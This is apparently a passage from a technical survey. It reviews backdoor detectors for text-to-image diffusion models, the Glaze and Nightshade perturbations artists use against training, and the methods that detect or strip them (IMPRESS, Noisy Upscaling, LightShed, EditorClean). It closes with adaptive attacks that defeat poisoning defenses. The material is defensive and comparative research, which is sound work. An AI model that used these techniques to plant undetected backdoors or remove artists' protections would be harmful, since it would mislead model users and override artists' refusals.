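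NaviT2I, also called NaviDet, masks the prompt's tokens one at a time and measures how much the denoising network's neuron activations change in the early denoising steps. Since masking an important word also changes the activations in a clean model, NaviT2I divides the activation change by the change in the prompt's meaning. It flags the prompt if this ratio is far higher for one token than for the others.

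A trigger that is a sentence structure is harder to find this way because it isn't contained in any single token. NaviT2I's AUC was 99.9% for Rickrolling and BadT2I, but 54.9%, close to guessing, for IBA, which uses such a trigger. NaviT2I can also miss backdoors that take effect later in denoising. In a separate test on the same version of Stable Diffusion, its AUC was 65.8% against a personalization attack whose effects appeared mostly in the middle and late steps.

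### Responses to scaled cross-attention

Li, Li and colleagues developed SET, which disturbs the model deliberately and measures its response. In a cross-attention layer, a matrix $S$ scores how relevant each token is to each part of the image, and a matrix $V$ contains the information that the tokens supply. SET multiplies the scores by a factor $\lambda$:

$$R^{\lambda} = \mathrm{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V$$

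A small $\lambda$ spreads attention evenly over the tokens, and a large one concentrates it on the highest-scoring tokens. The detector works as follows:

1. Run the model normally for the first five denoising steps and record the responses $R^1$.
2. Repeat this with $\lambda$ set to 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20.
3. Compute the mean squared difference between $R^\lambda$ and $R^1$ for each factor, step and selected layer, and put these numbers into one vector.
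4. Using 1,000 clean prompts, train a small network that maps such vectors into a compact region around a center $c$, and learn the region's radius.
5. Flag any new prompt whose vector falls outside the region.

The SET paper proves that near $\lambda = 1$ the average response shift grows as $\Gamma(\lambda-1)^2$, so clean and triggered prompts become separable if their coefficients $\Gamma$ differ. But the theorem assumes this difference instead of deriving it from the backdoor, and SET uses values of $\lambda$ far from 1, so the evidence for the method is experimental.

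They compared SET with older detectors on 1,000 prompts per attack, half of them with a trigger. DAA, from *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), tracks how attention changes during denoising. The AUCs on Stable Diffusion v1.4 were:

| Detector | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, FTT | 99.9% | 73.3% | 72.3% | 36.3% | 40.9% |
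| T2IShield, CDA | 99.9% | 96.1% | 99.8% | 45.0% | 5.5% |
| UFID | 37.4% | 99.9% | 28.7% | 49.0% | 13.7% |
| NaviT2I | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 70.8% | 54.9% |
| DAA (better version) | 96.0% | 82.0% | 97.3% | 76.6% | 78.3% |
| SET | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 83.4% | 92.9% |

The older detectors do much better on the two attacks that use poisoned data than on EvilEdit, which edits the weights. SET has the best average, but its threshold is less reliable than its ranking. Against IBA, it classified only 64.9% of prompts correctly, whereas an AUC of 93% would normally allow an accuracy of about 85%.

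SET is also very sensitive to the number of clean prompts. Its AUC was 95.1% with 1,000 prompts, but 61.8% with 800 and 44.5% with 1,200. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't find the right number, so SET may do much worse outside this test.

### Comparing the picture with the request

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BlackMirror*, also detect backdoors from the outputs alone, but compare each image with its prompt instead of with other images. Suppose a backdoor replaces dogs with cats. For the prompt "a dog under an umbrella", BlackMirror would proceed as follows:

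1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt: dog and umbrella.
2. A VLM lists the objects in the image several times, and BlackMirror keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists, here cat and umbrella.
3. The umbrella is in both lists, so it counts as safe. The added cat and the missing dog are suspicious.
4. BlackMirror removes safe objects from the prompt and generates five new images. This varies the prompt but should leave the trigger in place.
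5. For each suspicious object $o$, the VLM answers whether image $i$ contains it, which gives a probability $s_i(o)$. For an added object, the score over $N$ images is

$$s(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i(o)$$

For a missing object, BlackMirror uses $1-s_i(o)$ instead. It flags the prompt if any score exceeds 0.999.

The repetition is essential because image generators often add or omit objects even without a backdoor. Without steps 4 and 5, BlackMirror flagged 93% of the clean prompts. BlackMirror also checks for added patches and style changes.

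On Stable Diffusion v1.5, the three detectors had these results, with the share of triggered prompts caught first and the share of clean prompts flagged second:

| Attack and effect | BlackMirror | UFID | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, replaces an object | 90% / 14% | 76% / 52% | 80% / 4% |
| EvilEdit, replaces an object | 86% / 10% | 67% / 38% | 62% / 18% |
| BadT2I, adds a patch | 96% / 16% | 84% / 60% | 92% / 6% |
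| BadT2I, changes the style | 96% / 28% | 88% / 60% | 84% / 6% |
| VillanDiffusion, always the same image | 100% / 28% | 83% / 0% | 88% / 14% |
| Average of eight tests | 95% / 15% | 80% / 49% | 85% / 9% |

BlackMirror is clearly better than UFID except when the trigger always produces the same image. A public service using it would still reject about one clean prompt in seven, which would be a serious problem. The estimates are also rough. Rates such as 10.34% and 28.12% correspond to 3 of 29 and 9 of 32 prompts, which suggests some tests used only a few dozen clean prompts.

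### Triggers defined by meaning

An attacker can use a prompt's meaning as the trigger instead of fixed words. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, SemBD. In the main example, the trigger is a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, and all 100 new wordings of this scene activated the backdoor in the main test on Stable Diffusion v1.5. SemBD edits cross-attention weights directly, so the result doesn't show that planted image-caption pairs could create the same kind of backdoor.

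SemBD also makes the model generate a scene with several objects instead of one. The researchers tested it with both kinds of target on v1.5. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that each detector flagged, with a model without a backdoor for comparison:

| Model | NaviT2I | UFID | T2IShield, FTT | T2IShield, CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 9.8% | 18.7% | 11.4% | 5.4% |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.0% | 85.8% | 96.7% | 68.5% |
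| BadT2I | 96.0% | 46.5% | 13.6% | 7.4% |
| EvilEdit | 22.2% | 37.0% | 35.2% | 10.8% |
| SemBD, one object | 34.0% | 15.7% | 100% | 98.0% |
| SemBD, several objects | 12.0% | 20.1% | 25.8% | 2.0% |

With several objects, NaviT2I and UFID flagged triggered prompts about as often as they raised false alarms on the clean model. FTT's detection rate of 25.8% was somewhat higher than its false-alarm rate, but it varied between 12% and 36% when the attack was repeated with different random seeds. FTT's detection rate of 9% to 11% with BadBlocks is also no better than its false-alarm rate here.

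The one-object row shows that the meaning-based trigger alone doesn't defeat T2IShield. Attention still concentrates on the attacker's object, and T2IShield fails only when several objects split that attention. But FTT's accuracy with one object was 80.4%. If half the test prompts were clean, as in the paper's other accuracy tests, FTT caught every triggered prompt but also flagged about 39% of the clean ones.

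BlackMirror might do better against SemBD, because a picture of an astronaut on a horse is an obvious mismatch for a prompt about a cat and a butterfly. Chen and colleagues did not test this. They found that prompts that only resemble the trigger can also activate the backdoor, which could reveal it by accident. On SDXL, a larger model, descriptions that left out the cat still activated the backdoor 38% of the time.

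### Noise predictions over time, and removing the backdoor

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, consider an outside auditor who has no access to the weights but receives logs of the noise that the model predicts at each step. In a clean run, these predictions change gradually. A trigger pushes the image toward the attacker's target, which can cause a sudden change at some steps. For a prompt $c$, the auditor computes the mean squared difference between the predictions $\hat\epsilon$ at neighboring steps:

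$$\mathrm{TNC}_t(c) = \mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t(c),\,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}(c)\big)$$

The auditor uses 500 clean prompts to estimate the value's mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at each step. It flags a prompt as suspicious if its value exceeds $\mu_t + k_t\sigma_t$ at any step in the first part of denoising. The factor $k_t$ ranges from 2.5 to 6 and is larger at steps where values for clean prompts vary little, since a fixed factor caused too many false alarms there.

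The goal is to audit a model, but this test judges individual prompts, so it finds a backdoor only if the logs contain a prompt with the trigger. Across five attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.4, its average AUC was 90.8%, compared with 84.4% for NaviT2I. Its AUC was lowest against EvilEdit, at 80.4%. The auditor also needs a separate baseline for each setting of the guidance scale, which controls how closely the image follows the prompt.

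Once the auditor has found a triggered prompt, the model's owner can use it to remove the backdoor:

1. A language model extends the prompt into 100 longer ones. It keeps the original wording, so the trigger remains even though nobody has identified it.
2. The suspect model and a reference model each generate an image for every prompt. The reference model needs only to respond normally to these prompts.
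3. The owner adds noise to both images and fine-tunes the suspect model for 50 updates, only at the denoising steps where the detector found anomalies.

The loss teaches the model to denoise the reference image correctly and to treat the backdoored image differently:

$$\lVert\hat\epsilon(x_{\text{ref},t}) - \epsilon\rVert^2 + 0.1\,\cos\big(\hat\epsilon(x_{\text{ref},t}),\,\hat\epsilon(x_{\text{poison},t})\big)$$

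The next table also gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much a model's images for ordinary prompts differ from a clean model's, so lower is better.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one token | 100% | 0% | 39.3 | 43.5 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 100% | 0% | 41.2 | 46.6 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% | 4% | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| Personalization attack | 92.9% | 2% | 54.8 | 35.1 |

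The repair took about three minutes on an A100 GPU. The average FID hardly changed, but only because a large improvement for the personalization attack offset worse scores for the other three. UCE, which edits a concept out of the model, left an average ASR of 23% and raised the average FID from 43 to 90.

The reference model in these tests was a clean copy of Stable Diffusion v1.4, the same model that the attacks had altered. Someone with a clean copy could use it instead of repairing the altered model, so the repair is mainly useful to companies that have added their own fine-tuning. The repair also targets only the backdoor that the flagged prompt activates.

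Fine-tuning on clean data without a triggered prompt is less effective. SemBD still succeeded more than 90% of the time after such fine-tuning, and pruning removed it only when image quality had also collapsed. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026), which plants several backdoors at once, found that further fine-tuning weakened them only gradually.

### Different tests and newer models

The same detector can have very different results in different papers. NaviT2I's AUC against EvilEdit was 70.8% in the tests by Li, Li and colleagues, 74.8% in those by Wang and colleagues, and 95.5% in those by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*. Results for T2IShield's CDA test varied even more. Its AUC against BadT2I on v1.4 was 99.8% in the tests by Li, Li and colleagues, but 51.4% or 57.8%, depending on the trigger, in those by Wang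 and colleagues. The papers used different prompts and sometimes different triggers, and each group's own detector had the best average AUC in that group's tests.

Li, Liu and colleagues propose NDDL, which trains a small network on clean prompts to predict how attention, the developing image and the predicted noise will change at the next step. Large prediction errors suggest a trigger. On v1.5, NDDL's AUC was between 97% and 99.2% for five attacks.

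Most of these tests use Stable Diffusion v1.4 or v1.5, which have an older type of denoising network called a U-Net. SDXL is a larger U-Net, while versions 3 and 3.5 use transformers. A few papers tested detectors on these newer models:

| Model | Attack | AUC, NaviT2I | AUC, newer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.5 | BadT2I, one token | 91.9% | 93.8% (Backdoor Sentinel) |
| SDXL | BadT2I, one token | 95.7% | 96.6% (Backdoor Sentinel) |
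| v3 Medium | BadT2I, one token | 50.5% | 83.0% (Backdoor Sentinel) |
| v1.5 | Rickrolling | 89.1% | 98.1% (NDDL) |
| v3.5 | Rickrolling | 82.5% | 92.7% (NDDL) |

NaviT2I did no better than guessing on version 3, and the newer detectors also lost accuracy. To make their method work on version 3, Wang and colleagues had to measure changes in the developing image instead of the predicted noise. The two transformer results each cover only one attack method, and neither covers edited weights, so a good result on version 1.5 is weak evidence that a detector will work on current image generators.

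### Judging a checkpoint without a triggered prompt

Elijah and TERD, the earliest checkpoint scanners for diffusion models, use trigger inversion to detect attacks that add a pattern $r$ to the noise from which generation starts. TERD treats each poisoned training image as a weighted mix of the original picture, ordinary noise and $r$, and searches for $r$. It then checks how much the reconstructed noise differs from ordinary noise. Elijah also removes the backdoor by retraining the model so that the reconstructed trigger no longer shifts its output. Neither method applies directly to text triggers, since words can't be adjusted gradually.

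TokenScanner avoids this search for LoRAs by trying every token in the vocabulary. If a trigger word recurs in the attacker's training prompts, each update changes the weights in a similar direction. The LoRA's total weight change $\Delta W$ then responds strongly to the trigger's embedding and less to others. For a token $w$, Liu and Zhang compute

$$\lVert\Delta W_K h(w)\rVert \cdot \lVert\Delta W_V h(w)\rVert$$

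where $h(w)$ is the token's embedding in a short prompt, and $\Delta W_K$ and $\Delta W_V$ are the changes to the two cross-attention matrices that process the text. They take the median over four prompts and all cross-attention layers. If the top five tokens account for an unusually large share of the top twenty's total score, the LoRA is suspicious. For LoRAs that also change the text encoder, they measure how far each token's embedding moves. A set of 200 harmless LoRAs supplies the thresholds.

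In tests on LoRAs for the Stable Diffusion v1.5 family, TokenScanner caught 96.6% of 840 backdoored LoRAs and flagged 11.0% of 840 popular public ones. Its lowest detection rate was 80%, for the VillanDiffusion attack. A scan took between 0.4 and 3.4 seconds, excluding model loading.

If 1% of public LoRAs had a backdoor, only about 8% of those flagged would be malicious. A stricter threshold would raise this to about 14% but catch only 84% of the backdoors. The list of suspicious words makes it easier to check an alarm. For 99.4% of the backdoored LoRAs, at least part of the trigger was among the top five tokens, so a user can generate images with those words and look for unexpected content.

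TokenScanner would probably miss a LoRA with a trigger like SemBD's, because no single token activates the backdoor. It also requires the exact changes that the LoRA makes to a base model. If a builder trained the base model itself on poisoned web data, there is no clean version to subtract.

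## How model trainers counter Glaze and Nightshade

Some artists who don't want anyone to train on their work alter their pictures before posting them, using Glaze or Nightshade, two free programs from a laboratory at the University of Chicago. The programs add a perturbation that people barely notice, but a model that trains on the altered picture learns something false. Together they have been downloaded more than 8.8 million times, according to the project page for LightShed, a method for defeating both.

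### What the two programs do

Glaze is meant to stop people from copying an artist's style. With about 20 of the artist's pictures, a copyist can fine-tune an image generator that then produces new pictures in the same style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, make the pictures look to the generator as if they were in another style. The program first repaints a copy of the picture $x$ in a target style $T$, such as Van Gogh's. It then searches for a small change $\delta$ to the original:

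$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),\,\Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{LPIPS}(x+\delta,\,x)<p$$

Here $\Phi$ is the encoder that an image generator uses to compress pictures, and $\Omega(x,T)$ is the repainted copy. LPIPS measures how different two images look to people, and Shan and colleagues set its limit $p$ to 0.05. Because the original and the copy show the same scene, the change mostly affects style.

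Nightshade targets the base model that everyone uses. It makes a picture of one concept, such as a dog, look to the generator like another, such as a cat. If $x^a$ is a typical picture of a cat, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, look for the change that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x^a)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{LPIPS}(x+\delta,\,x)<p$$

with $p=0.07$. The picture still shows a dog and its caption still mentions one, so this is clean-label poison. After enough such pairs, the model draws cats when users ask for dogs. There is no trigger, since the attack works on ordinary prompts.

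| | Glaze | Nightshade |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent the copying of one artist's style | Discourage training without permission |
| Model affected | A version fine-tuned on the artist's work | The base model, for all its users |
| Effect | Wrong style or visible flaws | Wrong subject or style for a common word |
| Images needed in tests | A quarter of the fine-tuning set still gave strong protection | About 100 per concept |

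Shan and colleagues asked artists to judge imitations made with Stable Diffusion 2.1. The artists judged the protection successful in 93% to 94% of ratings with Glaze, compared with less than 5% without it. When Glaze protected only a quarter of the pictures, the figure was still 87%.

### How many Nightshade images a large model would need

To test Nightshade, Shan and colleagues continued training three existing image generators on 100,000 new image-text pairs and trained a smaller one from scratch on a million. With 50 poisoned images per concept, the attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time. With 100, the SDXL generator failed to draw the requested concept 85% of the time, and it failed 76% of the time for closely related words. An attack that used only false captions needed 500 to 1,000 images.

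The figure of 100 depends on how little clean data there was about the targeted concept. In LAION-Aesthetic, a 600-million-pair subset of LAION-5B, 0.1% of captions contain the word "dog". At that rate, 100,000 new pairs would include only about 100 clean ones that mention dogs. In the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed for a 90% success rate grew in proportion to the amount of clean data about the concept, and averaged 2% of it.

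Unlike a backdoor trigger, the word "dog" also appears in many clean pairs, so adding clean data does dilute Nightshade. If the 2% rule held for a model trained from scratch on LAION-Aesthetic, artists would need far more than 100 images:

| Concept | Related pairs in LAION-Aesthetic | Nightshade images needed at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 19.7 million | 394,000 |
| Dragon | 624,000 | 12,500 |
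| Anime | 216,000 | 4,300 |
| Alien | 72,000 | 1,400 |

The artists would probably also have to agree on what dragons should turn into, because poisoned images with different targets partly cancel each other out. Updates to an existing model are more vulnerable to poisoning. They are also common. Several versions of Stable Diffusion were made by training earlier versions further.

Shan and colleagues also report that poisoning 250 concepts at once degraded SDXL's images in general. They used 25,000 poisoned images alongside 100,000 clean pairs, and artists could hardly poison that large a share of a web-scale dataset.

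### Compression, noise and upscaling

The simplest countermeasure is to process the pictures so that the perturbation no longer works. In the Glaze tests, Shan and colleagues added random noise to protected pictures or compressed them as JPEG files before fine-tuning. Artists still rated the protection successful at least 87% of the time. The rate was 85% when the researchers also cleaned up the imitations with a denoiser or an upscaler, which enlarges an image and fills in detail. Part of this success came from damage done by the processing, because a model fine-tuned on noisy pictures produces noisy pictures, and the artists counted a poor imitation as successful protection.

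Other protections are weaker against compression. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested four, none of them Glaze or Nightshade, by teaching a generator the styles of three artists. A CLIP model recognized the right style in at most 17% of the generator's pictures when the training images were protected, in 65% to 92% when the researchers compressed the protected images before training, and in 99.7% when the training images were unprotected.

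### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model has learned what ordinary pictures look like, so it can rebuild a protected picture without the perturbation. DiffPure does this by adding noise to the picture and then using the model to remove it. GrIDPure applies the same method to overlapping patches, so it is suitable for large pictures.

IMPRESS, published by Bochuan Cao and colleagues in 2023, uses only the generator's autoencoder, the part that compresses a picture and restores it. A clean picture comes back nearly unchanged, while a Glazed one changes more. IMPRESS therefore adjusts the protected picture $x_p$ until it survives the round trip:

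$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert (x_p+\delta)-\mathrm{VAE}(x_p+\delta)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{LPIPS}(x_p+\delta,\,x_p)<p$$

Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), the makers of Glaze, ran the IMPRESS code and disputed its success in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*. They point out that the original tests focused on famous painters such as Monet, whose styles the generator had already learned. For two living artists, the imitations had many visible flaws. IMPRESS also did badly on paintings with smooth surfaces, and it blurred unprotected pictures. The Glaze team also objects to measuring success with CLIP, because a CLIP model will classify a very bad cubist painting as cubism. They had used a CLIP measure in the original Glaze paper but dropped it in October 2023.

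### The user study of 2024

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, answered several of these objections by relying on human judgment and including living artists. They tested Glaze 1.1.1 and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures and generated images for ten prompts, both without a countermeasure and with four different ones: adding noise, DiffPure, an improved version of IMPRESS, and a new method called Noisy Upscaling.

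Noisy Upscaling adds random noise to the protected pictures and then runs them through Stable Diffusion's upscaler. The upscaler was trained on images containing random noise, so it removes such noise well, along with much of the protective perturbation. Compressing the pictures before upscaling, instead of adding noise, works badly because the upscaler magnifies compression flaws.

Five people recruited online compared each image from a model trained on the artist's protected work with one from a model trained on the unprotected work. They judged which looked better and, separately, which matched the artist's style better. The success rate is the share of judgments that favored the image made from protected work, so 50% means the protection had no visible effect and 0% means it always worked.

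Noisy Upscaling had a median success rate of around 40% or higher against each of the three tools. It worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so the objection about famous painters doesn't hold, at least for this method. Annotators still preferred the images made from unprotected work somewhat more often. That gap closed when Hönig and colleagues picked the best of the four countermeasures for each prompt, but this comparison favors the copyist, because the best of four attempts would usually beat a single one even if the protection did nothing.

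Even without any countermeasure, annotators preferred the image made from Glazed pictures 30% of the time, whereas the original Glaze evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the difference to their fine-tuning script, a standard one that they had not designed to defeat Glaze, and an artist can't know which script a copyist will use.

The annotators were not professional artists. Most artists the researchers approached did not want to join a study that might show the tools' weaknesses. The makers of Glaze had already argued that annotators like these often can't judge an imitation. Hönig and colleagues reply that such people may be an artist's customers, so the artist can still lose work to an imitation that satisfies them.

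The Glaze team first tested Noisy Upscaling with its own implementation, then found that Hönig and colleagues' code produced better pictures. The team says the effect varies considerably between styles and artists, and that Glaze 2.1 protects better than earlier versions. Hönig and colleagues had found that version 2.0 did not stop their methods. They acknowledge that version 2.1 defends against those methods specifically, but this doesn't help artists who already posted pictures protected with an older version.

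### Learning to recognize and subtract the perturbation

Anyone can download Glaze and Nightshade, apply them to ordinary pictures and compare the results with the originals. With enough such examples, a trainer can teach a network to recognize the perturbations.

Kim and Woo (2024), in *GLEAN*, trained a small network to predict the perturbation Glaze adds, which they then subtracted. The training set was 100,000 machine-made artworks with different versions and strengths of Glaze, including version 2.1. Twenty volunteers compared imitations based on original, Glazed and cleaned pictures. For Rembrandt, imitations based on the originals got 41% of the votes, those based on Glazed pictures 16%, and those based on cleaned pictures 43%. All three test artists were famous historical ones, which was also an objection to IMPRESS. GLEAN sometimes misidentified brushwork as Glaze and removed it.

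LightShed, which Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, introduced, also detects whether a picture is protected. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. An autoencoder suppresses the content of a picture $x$ and reconstructs only the perturbation $\hat\delta$.
2. The program computes the entropy of $\hat\delta$, a measure of how varied its values are. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the picture counts as protected.
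3. The program subtracts the perturbation to get $x-\hat\delta$.

For an unprotected picture, LightShed's reconstruction of the protective perturbation should be almost empty and have low entropy. LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. A single model can recognize images protected by several different tools.

General-purpose detectors had done much worse than LightShed. In the Glaze tests, an outlier detector found fewer than 53% of the protected pictures, and in the Nightshade tests, one that looked for unusual training gradients found fewer than 32% at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Those detectors relied on assumptions about what altered pictures look like, whereas LightShed is trained on the tools' own output. It might therefore miss perturbations from a new or private tool. If the makers of a public tool release a new version, the trainer can download it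 and make new examples.

The evidence for removal is less consistent. Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed effectively removed Nightshade's perturbations, but a later user study in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) found that it failed against Mist. Participants compared images from generators trained on photographs of cats. In more than 85% of the comparisons, they preferred the images based on unprotected photographs to those based on photographs that LightShed had cleaned.

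### Purifying with a different model

Glaze, Nightshade and similar tools compute their perturbations with one particular encoder or generator. Zhao and colleagues tested cleaning the pictures with a different type of model. The perturbation has little effect on the cleaning model, which rebuilds the picture without most of the perturbation. If the cleaning works, whoever cleaned the picture can use it with any generator.

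Zhao and colleagues' purifier, EditorClean, uses FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter transformer image model. The protections in the main test targeted Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has a U-Net. They fine-tuned FLUX.1 for about four hours on about 2,000 unprotected pictures, training it to reproduce noisy pictures without the noise.

They then tested six protections, again not including Glaze or Nightshade, on 2,100 image-editing tasks. The table shows how closely the edited pictures matched edits of the untouched originals, measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels. Higher values mean a closer match. The last column comes from the style test described above, which used perturbations half as strong.

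| Purifier | Time per image | PSNR, protected pictures | PSNR, clean pictures | Style recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 13.8–16.0 | Identical | 1–17% |
| JPEG compression | Not reported | 16.3–18.4 | 22.2 | 65–92% |
| IMPRESS | 12 minutes | 13.7–15.9 | 20.8 | Not tested |
| GrIDPure | 3 minutes | 16.1–16.6 | 16.6 | 77–94% |
| EditorClean | 1 minute | 17.5–19.4 | 19.6 | 98–99.7% |

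The column for clean pictures shows how much a purifier changes a picture that has no protection to remove. EditorClean's results for protected pictures come close to this limit of 19.6, so most of the remaining difference comes from the purifier rather than the protection. IMPRESS usually made protected pictures no easier to edit, which supports the Glaze team's complaints about quality. The style column relies on CLIP, the measure the Glaze team objects to, but a separate image-quality measure also returned nearly to its level for unprotected pictures.

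When Zhao and colleagues computed three of the protections against another transformer, EditorClean still restored the edits better than GrIDPure or compression. Its advantage therefore did not depend on moving from a U-Net to a transformer.

Pleimling and colleagues gave protected pictures to existing image models with a prompt such as "Denoise the image", instead of training a purifier. In their study of Mist, images based on photographs cleaned by GPT-4o, OpenAI's commercial model, were judged to show a cat better than those based on photographs cleaned by Noisy Upscaling or LightShed in 87% to 100% of comparisons. Only six participants made these comparisons. The images based on GPT-4o's cleaned photographs also beat those based on unprotected photographs more than 80% of the time, which suggests that GPT-4o improved the photographs as well as cleaning them. This is harmless with cats,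 but a model that alters a painting in this way may replace the brushwork that a copyist wants to learn.

They also tried to build protections that could survive the purifier by including it in the search for the perturbation. The purifier still defeated 83% of the new perturbations for a tool against face manipulation, and practically all of them for a tool that traces the use of pictures in training.

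### Why the artist has to move first

An artist must choose a perturbation before posting a picture, while a copyist can save the picture and wait for a better way to remove the perturbation. The artist can upload a new version, but copies of the old one may remain in web archives and datasets. Hönig and colleagues conclude that no update can repair this disadvantage. Many of the methods they used to defeat the tools existed before the tools did.

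Shan and colleagues, who made Glaze, agree that its protection is temporary. They wrote in 2023 that they were "under no illusion" that it would last and had repeatedly told users so. They see Glaze as a way to help artists until laws or regulations do. The disagreement is about whether temporary protection is better than none. Hönig and colleagues fear that artists will post work they would otherwise have held back. But holding work back can also harm artists. In the survey for the Glaze paper, more than 95% of artists posted their work online, and 53% of those expected to post less or had already removed pictures because of AI. More than half of this group thought doing so would significantly hurt their careers.

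Waiting for better defenses helps a company training a base model less than it helps someone copying an artist's style. Nightshade only has to get past the filters in use when the company trains its model. A better filter that appears a year later can clean the data for the next model, but the company would still have to retrain the current one or return to an earlier version.

### What a web-scale trainer would do

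Ordinary alignment filters, which work like a CLIP-score threshold, catch only about half of Nightshade's poisoned pairs. At a threshold that discarded 10% of clean pairs, Shan and colleagues caught 89% of poisoned pairs with false captions but only 47% of Nightshade pairs. Of 300 poisoned images per concept, 159 remained, and the attack's success rate fell by less than four percentage points. Replacing all captions with machine-written ones lowered the success rate by less than six points.

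Shan and colleagues think the filter misses so much because its encoder captures an image's general content, while the generator's encoder has to preserve fine detail. The perturbation changes that detail, so the filter's encoder still represents the image as a dog. They suggest that a filter sensitive to the same features as the generator might work better, but they did not test one, or thresholds as strict as DataComp's.

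A detector like LightShed would be more useful. In Foerster and colleagues' test, 0.02% of Nightshade images got past it. At that rate, 200 out of a million would remain, spread over many concepts. Even if the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean images, a trainer with a billion images would lose only a million, far fewer than quality filters already discard.

The trainer could then drop the flagged pictures or purify and keep them. Purifying a billion pictures with EditorClean would take about 17 million GPU-hours on the consumer graphics card that Zhao and colleagues used, whereas training the first version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 GPU-hours. Purifying only a million flagged pictures would still take 17,000 GPU-hours and add almost nothing to a dataset of a billion, so a web-scale trainer has good reason to drop them. A copyist with 20 pictures by one artist has good reason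 to purify them, because the same method takes only 20 minutes.

No public count of protected pictures in any training set appears to exist. The addresses in LAION-5B and CommonPool date from 2022 or earlier, before Glaze came out in March 2023, so those datasets can contain Glazed pictures only where an artist has since replaced the original at the same address. A trainer who checks hashes would reject the replacement. Newer crawls must contain some protected pictures. If each of the 8.8 million downloads had led to ten protected pictures in a dataset of 5 billion, those pictures would make up 1.8% of the dataset and a larger share of its artworks. This estimate is probably high, and it counts Glaze as well as Nightshade.

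No company appears to have reported that Nightshade damaged one of its models. The Chicago group told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about the method before publishing it, so they had time to prepare. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no harm occurred, because a company could fix a problem found before release without telling anyone. But the lack of reports is consistent with the estimate that poisoning a large model trained from scratch would take thousands of poisoned images per concept.

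### Consent and data integrity

Many artists object mainly to the use of their work without permission or pay. One participant in the Glaze survey would have had "no problem" with AI art if companies had asked and paid the artists. Artists can join opt-out lists or tell crawlers to stay away, but trainers are free to ignore both, and artists can't easily tell whether they have. Lawsuits are slow, and copyright protects particular works, not a style. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*, the artist Karla Ortiz told Ben Zhao, who works on both tools, that she would love a program that made bananas appear whenever someone used her name in a prompt. For these artists, Nightshade gives trainers a reason to respect refusals they could otherwise ignore.

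Trainers can argue that Nightshade also harms people who have done nothing wrong. A poisoned base model gives wrong pictures to all its users, and the damage can spread to other artists. When Shan and colleagues poisoned the concept "fantasy art", the model also failed to imitate the fantasy painter Michael Whelan, whom they had not targeted. Trainers can't tell from the perturbation who added it or why, so even a trainer who has permission to use a picture may not know that it is poisoned. Someone could also use the method to sabotage a model. Trainers therefore have a legitimate reason to look for poisoned pictures, whatever one thinks of training without consent.

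Dropping the pictures that a detector flags gives the trainer clean data and keeps the artist's work out of the model. Shan and colleagues expected this, and wrote that Nightshade would work as a "do-not-train" filter even if trainers could detect it. A detector like LightShed would then help enforce the artists' wishes, although its makers presented it as a warning. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists must know "they are still at risk". Her group shares the code only with researchers who request it.

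Purifying a picture and training on it anyway is harder to justify, because the trainer has detected the artist's objection and overridden it. It may also violate Section 1201 of US copyright law, which forbids people to circumvent technical measures that control access to a work, though Shan and colleagues regard this as an open question. Since anyone can still view a Glazed picture, a court might decide that Glaze does not control access to it.

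## Clean-label and adaptive attacks that test these defenses

Nightshade gets past caption filters because its captions are accurate. The other defenses also rely on assumptions about the poison, and attackers can read the papers that describe those assumptions.

| Defense | Assumption | Attack that breaks it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-score filters | The caption doesn't fit the image | *Shadowcast*, with accurate captions | The filter caught none of the poison |
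| Outlier detection | Poisoned images are rare and isolated | *BadCLIP++*, with images close to the target class | DAO caught 68% of the poison |
| RoCLIP, SafeCLIP | The model learns false pairs slowly | *ToxicTextCLIP*, half successful after two passes | 71% and 64% of targeted attacks succeeded |
| Scanning and screening of images | The trigger is in the image | *ToxicTextCLIP*, with triggers in the text | These defenses don't examine text |
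| DECREE, InverTune | The trigger is small and local | BadVision, with a trigger over the whole image | DECREE missed it; 56% ASR after InverTune |
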